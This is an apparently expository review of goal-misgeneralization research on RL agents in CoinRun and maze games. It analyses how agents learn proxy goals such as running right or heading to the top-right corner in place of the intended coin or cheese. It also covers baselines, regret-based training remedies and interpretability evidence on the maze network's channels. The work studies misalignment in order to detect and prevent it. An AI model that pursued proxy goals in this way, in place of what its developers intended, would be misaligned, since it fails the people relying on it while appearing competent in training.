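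A simple model turns the two numbers into an estimate. Let a be the accidental rate and q the share of episodes in which the agent really seeks the coin. If it always succeeds when it seeks the coin, its success rate S is

$$S=q+(1-q)\,a \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{S-a}{1-a}$$

With S = 0.5913 and a = 0.5550, q is about 8%. The true value could be higher, since an agent that seeks the coin may die on the way. It could also be zero, because the scripted player plays badly as well as ignoring the coin. A skilled agent that ignored the coin would survive longer, cover more of the level and touch more coins by accident.

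Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation of the whole difference of 3.63 percentage points. Chance is not a good explanation, because random variation in the difference would be around 0.3 points if the scripted player also ran on 50,000 levels. They also looked at individual episodes to check what the trained agent was doing. In one, it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it, though a few chosen episodes can't show how common this behavior is.

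A better baseline keeps the agent's skill the same and removes only its view of the coin. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) retested the agent trained with the coin at the end, this time making the coin invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward as before. This comparison needs no scripted player and no assumption about skill, and the result strongly suggests that the agent picked up coins only when it happened to run into them.

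The baseline also depends on where coins can appear. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position and dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. This may put the coin in a runner's path more or less often than another placement rule would. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the original sweep's, and that one of the original researchers confirmed the two teams used different baselines. A success rate from one CoinRun study therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

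The choice of baseline can also change how impressive a remedy looks. Armstrong and colleagues presented their proprietary algorithm, ACE, as a solution to the CoinRun problem. ACE proposed two possible reward functions, from which a person could pick the right one. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The team calls this a more than fourfold improvement because the margin over the baseline rose from 3.63 to 16.20 points. The number of coins collected rose by about 21%. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows how far the agent is from the best achievable score. Measuring that would require an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, and the team doesn't report one.

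### Testing the proxy directly

The sweep showed that moving the coin during training helps, but it couldn't establish what the original agent, trained with the coin at the end, was pursuing. Langosco and colleagues ran two further tests on that agent to find out.

The agent's network has two outputs. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses that estimate to improve the actor. The team fed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage.

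They also measured which pixels most influenced the critic's estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They caution that the coin may still matter somewhat. The averages are stronger evidence because they come from directly comparing the critic's output with and without the coin.

This suggests that the critic had learned to value the wall. To test whether the actor had learned the same thing, the team made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal is to be at the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving to the right. If those cases were independent, the true rate of stopping or turning back is probably below 2.6%. The critic's estimate, however, was highest just before the wall.

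The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. The critic doesn't affect the agent's actions during play, so anyone who had examined only the critic would have misjudged where the agent was heading. Looking inside a network helps find candidate goals, but a behavioral test is still needed to show which one governs behavior.

The permeable wall test supports "move right" over "go to the wall", but an agent that had learned only to approach the wall might also have kept going. In training, the episode ended when the agent took the coin next to the wall, so it never had a chance to learn to stop there or come back. A "keep going right" shortcut would also pass through the wall every time, so the test helps identify where the agent is heading but doesn't show whether it has a goal at all.

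### Moving the coin a short way on most levels

Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end of the level the coin could appear, instead of how often it moved. For each training condition, they chose a starting point along the level, in steps of 10% of its length, and placed the coin randomly between that point and the end. They varied the test levels the same way. They used a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaged results over ten training seeds, and ran 1,000 test episodes per agent.

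Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level could get it wherever it was placed in the test. This tests the remedy harder than the first sweep did, because the coin appeared in places where these agents had never seen it. An agent that had only learned to run to the last fifth of the level and search there would have missed most coins placed earlier. In mazes, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues found that agents relied on location until the goal region was quite large.

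A page of recordings, *coinrun videos*, shows randomly selected episodes of two of these agents. The one trained with a fixed coin still dodges monsters and obstacles, but it runs to the end and stays there without reward until time runs out. The one trained on the rightmost 20% dodges just as well and takes the coin. The recordings show where failed episodes end, which the average reward doesn't show, and they are more trustworthy than hand-picked examples because they were selected at random.

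The 20% in this experiment and the 2% in the earlier one measure different things. In the earlier sweep, the coin was in its usual place on 98% of the training levels and could be anywhere on the other 2%. Here the coin never moved far, but on most levels it was at least slightly short of the end, so an agent that ran past it often lost reward. That may be why such a small displacement was enough, although an experiment would have to vary the distance and the share of levels separately to confirm it.

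### Why a few moved goals can be too few

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a mathematical reason why rare counterexamples may fail to remove a proxy goal. Training doesn't find the best policy, so they assume it stops at one whose average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a tolerance ε of the best. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, meaning that pursuing the proxy in them can lower the score by more than a margin C.

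Now take a policy π̃ that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Compared with the best policy π*, its average training loss is therefore

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi^*)-V_{\text{train}}(\tilde\pi)\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha$$

If α ≤ ε, this policy counts as near-optimal and training may stop at it, but in deployment, where a larger share β of levels is distinguishing, it can fall short of the best score by more than βC (their Theorem 1).

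Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, 10 of them distinguishing, and the best policy scores 0.9 on every level. A proxy-pursuing policy scores 0.9 on the 990 ordinary levels and 0.1 on the other 10. Its average is 0.892, only 0.008 below the best, so a training tolerance of 0.01 would not rule it out. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the proxy-pursuing policy scores 0.1 instead of 0.9.

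With 20 distinguishing levels, the same policy would fall 0.016 short in training and no longer qualify. It loses 0.8 on each distinguishing level, so its exact limit is 1.25% of levels. The theorem guarantees the problem only up to 1%, because it covers losses as large as 1 per level.

The theorem shows that a proxy-pursuing policy can pass, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Many other policies may be within the same tolerance, including ones that pursue the intended goal, and the theorem doesn't account for any bias the network has toward some of them. It also gives no way to measure ε in a real training run. So it implies that sufficiently rare counterexamples can fail to help, but we can't use it to predict a specific threshold, such as 2% or 10%.

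The second theorem concerns a different training objective based on regret, the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score on the same levels. An adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is largest, and training tries to minimize that regret. In the example, the adversary would pick only the 10 distinguishing levels, so the policy's regret would be 0.8 instead of 0.008, far above the tolerance.

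If training gets within ε of the best result for this objective, the policy falls at most ε short on any mixture of the available levels. The proof relies on the fact that a policy observing the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so the guarantee weakens if important parts of the level are hidden. It also depends on the adversary having access to distinguishing levels and on the reward being correct in those levels.

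Selecting mazes for high regret, not just for low scores, matters because it keeps the adversary from favoring unsolvable mazes, which have zero regret. When the team trained with an adversary that selected for low scores, for most training mixtures about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable. The agents learned almost nothing, because no policy can earn a reward in such a maze.

### The measured thresholds

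The team tested these ideas in the maze with the cheese in the corner and in two other mouse games. In one, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the other, the mouse needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for the chests. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that had learned to hoard keys would waste time collecting them.

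The standard method, domain randomization, draws new levels at random and includes a fixed share that distinguish the goal from the proxy. Agents trained this way pursued the proxy in the corner and key games until that share was around 10%, while about 1% was enough in the dish game. These experiments show that a small share of counterexamples, like the 2% in CoinRun, is not always enough.

The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer levels with the goal moved. One of them, PLR, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the stored levels. In the corner game, all these methods worked at a 1% share, and some worked at lower shares. When ACCEL was given the best possible score on each level, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three games even at the smallest positive share tested, 1 in 100,000.

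That version needs a program that solves every maze exactly, and researchers have no equivalent for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to estimate the best possible score from the agent's highest score so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the key game. The agent rarely opened many chests by chance on levels where chests were scarce, so the estimate was probably too low for the adversary to identify those levels as valuable.

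In the corner game, some trials are impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. This happens in about 7% of mazes with randomly placed cheese and about 18% of mazes with the cheese in the corner, where a few walls can easily seal it off.

### Did the agents really pursue the proxy?

To check whether the agents had lost competence, the team also scored them on the proxy goal, in much the same way as on the intended goal. In the corner game, an agent earned a point the first time it reached the corner, and in the dish game it earned one for collecting the dish. In the key game, the team recorded the average number of keys the mouse carried. At most three chests were available, so carrying more than three keys suggested excessive collecting.

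This check is clearest in the dish game, because collecting either object ends the episode. When the cheese and the dish are in different places, episodes split by outcome into those where the agent collects the cheese, the dish or neither. In the corner game, an agent can visit the corner and then collect the cheese, so a high proxy score doesn't rule out success.

The agents scored well on ordinary levels, except in the key game when all training levels were distinguishing. Those agents had never seen an ordinary level, with few keys and many chests, and they scored worse on those levels. Replacing all the ordinary levels with distinguishing ones had created a new gap between training and testing.

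### Goal or training signal?

The proxy scores support the claim that agents below the threshold pursued the proxy. But several results suggest that the threshold's position mostly reflects how strongly training pushed against that goal, so it may reveal little about the goal itself.

The share sounds like a property of the environment, but what matters to the learner is the number of counterexamples it meets. In the corner and dish games, each update used a batch from 256 parallel games, and there were about 6,100 updates in 200 million steps. If domain randomization drew one new level per game for each batch, the approximate numbers were:

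| Share of distinguishing levels | Per batch of 256 | In the whole training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 26 | 160,000 |

At a share of 0.1%, about three out of four batches would contain no counterexample. Longer training provides more counterexamples and more time to learn from each. In the dish game, agents trained at this share gradually stopped pursuing the dish when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained them beyond 200 million steps. A sweep run only at the longer training time would have placed the threshold lower. But for smaller shares, domain randomization didn't come close even after 1.5 billion steps to what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

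The horizontal axis shows the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying supply, but the regret-based methods usually select those levels much more often than they occur there, so their agents train on a larger share than the axis shows. Part of the difference between the methods' curves may disappear if one plots failures against the share of levels the agents actually trained on. In the extreme case, when ACCEL could move the cheese freely while editing levels, it prevented goal misgeneralization even though the underlying supply contained no distinguishing levels.

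The threshold depends on how easily the network can learn the proxy, as well as on the strength of the signal. In the dish game, the agent receives the maze as a stack of simple maps, one for each type of object. The main experiments gave it six identical maps of the dish and only one of the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the team reduced the six maps to one, even domain randomization became fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. With more copies, it was much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish, although the reward, the goals and the share of distinguishing levels stayed the same.

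An agent's goal may not switch all at once, even if the average score has a threshold. Maps of individual agents in the corner game, one for each training setup, show that a higher share or a better training method generally increased the number of cheese positions an agent could handle. Some agents did well over most of the maze but still failed when the cheese was in certain places. Describing such an agent as pursuing either the cheese or the corner would leave out part of its behavior.

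## Mazes: the size of the goal region and the distance to the goal

Langosco and colleagues also trained a family of agents on a maze game in which a mouse starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese appeared only within a square region in the top right corner, whose side ranged from 1 to 16 cells depending on the agent. The team then tested every agent on mazes where the cheese could be in any open cell, so this is a training-side sweep.

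In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did something close to a test-side sweep on the same family. They studied which test mazes the agent trained on the 5 by 5 region failed. They also looked inside its network, so their explanation of the failures isn't based only on a curve.

### Enlarging the region in training

The agent reached the cheese in fully random mazes more often when the training region was larger, but it still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly within the last 20% of the level was enough to prevent this. The maze agent trained on a 5 by 5 region, which spans 20% of each side of the largest mazes, still often ran to the corner.

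Mini and colleagues report that the agents trained on sizes 1 and 2, at the low end of the curve, never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region. The high end came up in an informal exchange under a follow-up post by Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, who co-wrote the paper. A reader guessed that the agent trained on the 15 by 15 region would get the cheese more than 95% of the time. A team member pointed to the original curve and called this a nice prediction, but had also found a few recordings in which that agent didn't go to the cheese.

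Enlarging the goal region both moves the cheese farther from the corner in large mazes and increases the share of training mazes in which the cheese can be anywhere. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and their sides are always odd numbers. In the largest, a 5 by 5 region covers 4% of the area and a 15 by 15 region covers 36%, but in a maze of 5 by 5 or smaller, the 5 by 5 region covers the whole maze. If all twelve sizes are equally common, the cheese can be anywhere in one-sixth of the training mazes with the 5 by 5 region and in seven-twelfths with the 15 by 15 region.

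The curve also has more than one possible explanation. An agent trained on size 1 never has to recognize cheese, because the cheese is always in the corner. A larger region reduces the reward for running to the corner, and it also gives the agent practice in spotting cheese and finding routes to it. Either change would raise the success rate, so the rise alone doesn't show whether agents trained on smaller regions failed because they had learned to pursue the corner or because they lacked these skills.

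Mini and colleagues describe one network per region size, so differences between neighboring sizes partly reflect random variation between training runs. The general pattern is probably not due to chance, since one of the team retrained networks of the same design and saw similar behavior.

### Mazes where the cheese and the corner compete

In many test mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so you can't tell which goal an agent is pursuing. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. These mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares.

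The team ran the agent once in each of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese inside the 5 by 5 training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

The filtering affects the size of the effect. If the agent succeeded in all of the discarded mazes, its success rate over the full 10,000 would be about 85%. A curve that averages over all random mazes, as in the training-side sweep, therefore includes many trials that an agent with either goal would pass.

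Mini and colleagues note that in some mazes the mouse reached neither the cheese nor the corner, so the 71.4% still doesn't divide the outcomes between the two. In one of their examples, the mouse settles toward the bottom right. Counting every maze where the mouse missed the cheese as a trip to the corner would overstate how well the agent pursues the corner.

To find out what distinguishes successes from failures, the team used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. They tried eleven features, nearly all of them distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner. Each distance came in two versions: the straight line and the number of steps through the maze. They kept three features whose coefficients had stable signs across many repetitions:

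| Distance | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 |

All three coefficients are negative, so larger distances go with fewer successes. On mazes not used for fitting, the regression predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. Always predicting success would be right 71.4% of the time, so the regression makes a bit over a third fewer errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent picks its moves at random from the probabilities its network produces, so a second run in the same maze could end differently.

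### What the coefficients mean

With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three distances in the order of the table, the fitted model is

$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.355-1.405\,x_1-0.577\,x_2-0.516\,x_3)}}$$

The distances in this formula must be rescaled values, not numbers of squares. In every maze that passed the filter, the cheese is at least five squares from the corner. Putting x₁ = 5 into the formula gives a success rate of 0.3% even before subtracting anything for the other two distances, but the agent's actual rate was 71.4%. The usual rescaling subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the distance varies between mazes.

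Assuming that was the method, the formula gives a success rate of 79% for a maze with average distances. The rate falls to 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, and to 19% if it is two standard deviations farther. Increasing either of the other two distances by one standard deviation lowers the rate only to about 69% or 70%.

Logistic regression produces a smooth S-shaped curve whatever the data look like, even if the real success rate drops suddenly at a certain distance. So although these numbers have the same S-shape as the logistic curve for an agent with two competing goals, that shape is not evidence that this agent has two competing goals.

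### Distances that move together

The maze and all the distances changed every time, unlike in a proper test-side sweep. The random placement of the cheese supports the conclusion that its position affects success, but it doesn't show which distance is responsible, because cheese that is farther away by one measure is usually farther away by the others too.

A common measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor. If the other features account for a fraction R² of the variation in one feature, then

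$$\text{VIF}=\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

and the variance of that feature's coefficient is larger by this factor than it would be if the features were unrelated. Mini and colleagues treat anything above 4 as a warning. When they used the six most predictive distances together, the factor was about 108 for two of them, the straight lines from the cheese to the corner square and from the cheese to the 5 by 5 corner region. That is unsurprising, since the two are almost the same distance.

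Collinearity is much milder among the three distances the team kept. Peli and Alex report variance inflation factors of 1.05 for the distance between cheese and corner and about 4.65 for the other two, which are the step count and the straight-line distance between the same two points. Those two have a correlation of 0.886, so their coefficients are about twice as uncertain as they would be if the two distances were unrelated.

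The sizes of the coefficients vary between regressions. The coefficient for the distance between cheese and corner is −1.405 with three features and −2.522 with six. In a smaller sample of about 550 mazes, the same agent's coefficients were −0.348 for steps to the cheese and −0.745 for the straight line, the reverse of their order in the larger sample. Mini and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't depend on the sizes and that the signs and their stability are better evidence. But the signs are a little less stable than they suggest. They report that none of the three coefficients changed sign when they repeated the regression on 200 random subsets of the features, whereas Peli and Alex mention a few sign changes for the distance between cheese and corner.

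Another check is to drop one distance from the regression and see how much accuracy falls. Without the distance between the cheese and the corner, accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9%. Without the step count it falls to 81.9%, and without the straight-line distance to the cheese, to 81.7%. On 5,239 mazes, an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the last two losses may be noise. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, Peli and Alex found no loss when they dropped the straight-line distance.

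Peli and Alex are nevertheless confident that the number of steps matters, and only weakly believe that the straight-line distance does. Their greater confidence in the number of steps comes from mazes they edited by hand, not from the regression, where removing either distance lowers accuracy by about the same amount. In the pair of mazes they show, the straight-line distances are equal, but the walls make the route from the decision square to the cheese much longer in one of them. The agent is far less likely to set off toward the cheese in that maze. They write that such edits reliably had this effect, whereas edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

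These edits come closer to a real sweep than the regression does, even though they test only two values. To rule out the possibility that a longer route merely gives the mouse more chances to make a mistake, the team looked at the probability that its first move from the decision square is toward the cheese. This probability doesn't depend on how well the mouse manages the rest of the route.

The other agents in the family show roughly the same pattern. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for region sizes 3 to 15. The number of steps and the distance between cheese and corner had negative coefficients for all thirteen agents. The straight-line distance to the cheese had a negative coefficient for nine agents, zero for three, and a positive one for the agent trained on size 14. The team left out sizes 1 and 2 because those agents didn't go after distant cheese at all.

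The coefficient for the distance between cheese and corner is similar for training regions of size 3 (−1.935) and size 15 (−1.726). Agents trained on large regions fail less often, but their failures still seem to occur mostly when the cheese is far from the corner. The estimates for the largest regions are imprecise because they rely on few failures. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time fails only about 28 times in 550 mazes.

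### A cliff, a slope or a switch

Peli and Alex describe the effect of distance as fairly smooth, "without rapid jumps or thresholding". The regression can't establish that, for the reason already given. The team's heatmaps are better evidence because they show raw success rates. Their axes show how far the cheese is to the left of the corner and how far below it. In 10,000 mazes with a decision square, the agent always succeeded when the cheese was inside the 5 by 5 training region. Success became rarer as the cheese moved farther away, though the decline wasn't linear.

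A heatmap of this kind could still hide a threshold. To get enough mazes in each cell, the team grouped the positions into patches of 5 by 5 squares, which would blur any drop narrower than that. The patch with the fewest mazes had 35, so a measured rate of 50% there has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Each patch also averages over many mazes, so if the agent switches abruptly at a different distance in each maze, the average declines gradually, like the average over the robot arm's ten tolerances.

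Several people had predicted a threshold before they saw any of this. TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, described the agent's training and asked readers to write down what they expected. TurnTrout is the forum name of Alex Turner, who supervised the project, and the team had finished its first round of experiments but not yet published them. The replies about the failure curve disagreed:

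- One reader expected success to fall off sharply with the distance between mouse and cheese, perhaps with a limit at five squares. This reader had already talked with the team and warned that the answer might be influenced by that.
- Another also expected a distance threshold, and thought that success would fall off faster with distance when the cheese lay below or to the left of the mouse.
- A third expected a sudden switch with the size of the maze. In very small mazes the mouse would take the shortest path to the cheese, and in very large ones it would first go to the top right.
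- A fourth expected the probability of reaching the cheese to decline as the cheese moved away from the training region.

The fourth prediction fits the published results best. A fixed limit of five squares around the mouse fits badly, because the strongest predictor is the cheese's distance from the corner, not from the mouse. The team also shows one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese fairly near the corner, and another in which it ignores cheese two squares from its starting point. These examples are hand-picked, but a simple distance limit could not explain both.

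The predicted switch with maze size is harder to judge. Size was not among the eleven features in the regression, and it is correlated with all of the distances, since only a large maze has room for cheese far from the top right-hand corner. An agent that changed its behavior at a certain maze size would therefore produce negative coefficients for distance too. In later experiments on the same network, with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner, the agent reached it in 40% of 15 by 15 mazes but very rarely in 25 by 25 mazes. But the cheese is also ten squares farther from the top in the larger mazes, so this comparison can't separate size from distance either. Placing the cheese at the same offset from the top right-hand corner in mazes of several sizes would separate the two.

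One reader also gave a 90% probability that cheese nearer the corner in a straight line would attract the mouse more, and this prediction held up. The reader gave 92% to the same prediction for the number of steps between cheese and corner, but with the other distances held constant, the coefficient for steps was positive, meaning that more steps went with more successes. This may have a simple explanation, which depends on what kind of goal the agent has.

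### Two goals switched on by context

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has at least two goals, the cheese and the corner, and that the features of a maze determine which one it pursues. They base this partly on the regression, arguing that if three distances predict the agent's choice, the choice depends on context and isn't random.

The inference is correct, but predictability doesn't show that the agent has two goals. An agent whose only goal is cheese and that detects it only at close range would also be predictable from distances. So would an agent with no goal whose habits happen to lead to the cheese in some mazes. The team's further evidence comes from inside the network.

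Even if the agent does have two goals, it may not need context to switch between them. Suppose it values the cheese at V_c and the corner at V_k, and every step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1. If the cheese is p steps from the decision square and the corner is q steps away, the agent goes for the cheese when

$$\gamma^{p}\,V_c>\gamma^{q}\,V_k \qquad\text{or}\qquad p-q<\frac{\ln(V_c/V_k)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

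If each goal has a fixed value across mazes and the agent chooses between them only by route length, straight-line distance should make no difference. Peli and Alex therefore treat the effect of straight-line distance as evidence against any simple account of this kind. They prefer to describe the agent as a set of "shards", a term from a theory that treats a trained agent as a bundle of influences whose strengths vary with the situation.

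One result that Peli and Alex set aside fits the simple account. Because the mazes have no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so its length is p + q. In a regression that already includes p, a positive coefficient for p + q means that the agent chooses the cheese more often when the corner is farther away, as the inequality predicts. Adding this distance raised the accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, with a coefficient of 1.099. Peli and Alex discounted the result because the distance had a negative coefficient on its own and they saw no intuitive mechanism for the change in sign. The features are so closely related that the coefficient isn't strong evidence for a discounting agent, but the team could test the idea by using their maze editor to lengthen only the route to the corner and see whether the mouse turns toward the cheese.

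Discounting still doesn't explain the largest effect, which is that of the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. Peli and Alex suggest that a more elaborate set of fixed values might explain it. The agent would receive a little value at every step for being near the corner and a constant value for being on the cheese, and it wouldn't take into account that the cheese ends the episode. They doubt this model would predict the details well, but they don't rule it out.

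### One goal and poor perception

Another possible explanation is that the agent's goal is the cheese, but it can't detect the cheese from far away and goes to the corner by default. The results from inside the network are evidence against at least the simple form of this explanation.

The network receives an image of the whole maze at every step, so the cheese is always in view. It processes the image in channels, which are grids of numbers that each roughly correspond to a map of the maze. Among the 128 channels about halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found eleven whose high values follow the cheese when it moves. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a later study of the network, also found that all layers encode the presence of the cheese, but that the cheese affects behavior only in certain parts of the maze.

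To test whether the eleven channels affect the agent's choices, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should redirect the agent when the other maze has its cheese elsewhere and make no difference when the cheese is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place.

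The gap of 29 points is much too large to be chance. The 11% means that either the channels also carry other information or mixing values from two mazes slightly disturbs the network. The channels may still matter in the other 60% of mazes, because the new position will often lie in the same direction from the decision square as the old one. Averaged over all the open squares in a maze, though, the action probabilities shifted by only 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88% with it in the same place, compared with 0.54% and 0.60% for eleven channels chosen at random.

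The examples of replaced values are direct evidence about perception. When the team took the values from a maze with the cheese near the corner, the mouse went to that position. When the cheese in the source maze was far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored it and went to the top right. The network had information about the cheese in both cases, but this information guided the mouse only when the position was close to where cheese had been in training.

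The team also strengthened the signal artificially by setting a single value in one channel to 5.5, far above the level that real cheese produces, at the point corresponding to a chosen square. This often drew the mouse to that square, but it did not work for every square. In 100 mazes without cheese, the probability that the mouse would follow the path to the chosen square was lower when the square was farther from the route between the start and the corner.

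This experiment is the closest the team came to a test-side sweep, with an imaginary goal instead of cheese. Like other averages over mazes, its curve mixes the effect of distance with that of maze size, because only large mazes contribute long distances. However, the edit raised the probability at every distance compared with the untouched network, so the artificial signal had some effect throughout but was often too weak to outweigh the pull toward the top right.

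If weak perception were the problem, a stronger signal should also help with real cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the same maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it, which should make the cheese more conspicuous, didn't change that probability.

A subtler version of the perception account is still possible, in which the network represents the cheese's location but fails to work out how to get there. Each layer passes information only between nearby squares, so tracing a long route through the walls is hard for this kind of network. That would explain why the mouse is less likely to set off when the cheese is more steps away, but not why cheese two squares away fails to attract the mouse when the cheese is far from the corner.

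### A bundle of directional habits

Two findings also make the corner goal less clear. Mini and colleagues observed that the mouse often stops short of the corner. In another test, they moved a maze's top-right open square higher and measured how the network's activity changed. Adding this change to the network's activity made the mouse more likely to go to the extreme top right, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. If the network stored a single corner goal with adjustable strength, subtracting should have worked too.

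Later work on the same network looked closer to the output for what produces its moves and found channels tied to directions. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still keeps a map of the maze) tends to be active when the way to the cheese leads up. When the cheese was in the training region and the channel's activity was high, up was almost always the right way to go, and the mouse went up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of 1,000 large mazes with high activity, but usually not toward the cheese. Channel 73 is linked to moving right in the same way, and channel 21 seems to be linked to moving down or left.

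Changing the values of channel 121 raised the success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner. This supports a causal role for the channel, which had evidently been pushing the mouse upward, away from the cheese, in some of these mazes. The effect is modest, and many other channels contribute to each move.

This suggests a mechanism with no explicit switch between goals. Many components add weight to a direction, some because of where the cheese is and others because the route leads toward the top right, and the mouse moves in the direction with the largest total. In training, the two groups almost always favored the same direction. The farther the cheese is from the corner, the more often they favor different ones, and the less reliably channel 121 indicates the way to the cheese. The success rate would then fall gradually with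 distance, even though no component measures that distance.

The directional account therefore explains the failure curve about as well as the two-goal account, and it may be the same account at a lower level. People would usually say that a group of components has a goal if it pushes toward the cheese from many different squares, around walls and through side passages. But these components respond to the situation in ways you wouldn't expect from a fixed goal, as when the mouse settles halfway up the right-hand side. The readers TurnTrout asked beforehand gave probabilities from 0.5% to 80% that the network plans for a single objective, and several thought the answer would most likely be something stranger than one goal or several.

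How a network represents its targets may also depend on how many it has. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the work of Mini and colleagues, found no specialized channels for the different targets. The paper reports that strongly negative values mark the regions that matter to the agent, and that these values rise as the agent collects the objects. Adding the same amount to every value in a channel was enough to redirect the agent completely. The cheese-tracking channels are good evidence about the maze agent, but evaluators can't assume that another agent with a similar failure curve will have such channels.

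## Color and texture changes

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so the agent couldn't rely on position. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but usually went for the gem. Excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The team concluded that the agent had generalized by color rather than shape.

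This was a forced choice with only one pair of objects. A later study varied the colors and reached a narrower conclusion.

### What the agent could see

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) first tried to reproduce the result. They noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, a square is then two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking completely erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%.

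They therefore call the original result relatively weak. A rough calculation can assume that the objects vanish independently of each other. The agent would then see only the gem in 40% of mazes, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference would go for the only object it could see, and would pick either one half the time if it saw both or neither. It would choose the gem in 40% + 20% + 5% = 65% of mazes, so the baseline for comparison is nearer 65% than 50%. The observed 89% is still about five standard errors above 65%, so the agent probably did favor the gem.

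Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze. It is always 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the mouse can reach either object without crossing the other. Reaching either object ends the episode. The lines and gems come in eight pure colors. Training one agent took 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

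### Preference plotted against capability

The first experiment used 100 agents that differed only in their training seed, which also determined the training levels. Each agent learned to reach a yellow line and then played the same 1,000 test levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent as a dot. The vertical axis shows how often the agent reached one object before the other, and the horizontal axis shows its average episode length, a measure of lost capability. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random takes 96.

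An agent with short episodes and a strong preference is competently pursuing something, while an agent near 96 steps is no longer competent. The plot therefore gives much of the information that an outcome split would, for each agent separately. To find out what a full preference looks like, the researchers made one of the two objects invisible. An agent heading for the yellow line still stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they count choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

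With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the gem, as in 2022. With a green line, most agents also stayed capable, but many preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had chosen the gem over the red line because they valued color over shape, they should have chosen it over the green line too.

### A detector for one color channel

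The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. These are the color channels. Yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel or through the green one. Training rewards both equally. On a black background, the choice of channel determines what the agent can detect in the test:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
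|---|---|---|
| Red | both visible | only the gem visible |
| Green | only the gem visible | both visible |

In a channel where both objects are visible, the line looks exactly as it did in training, while the gem has a new shape. An agent could then choose the line and appear to prefer shape. The same agent would appear to prefer color if the tester had given the line the other color.

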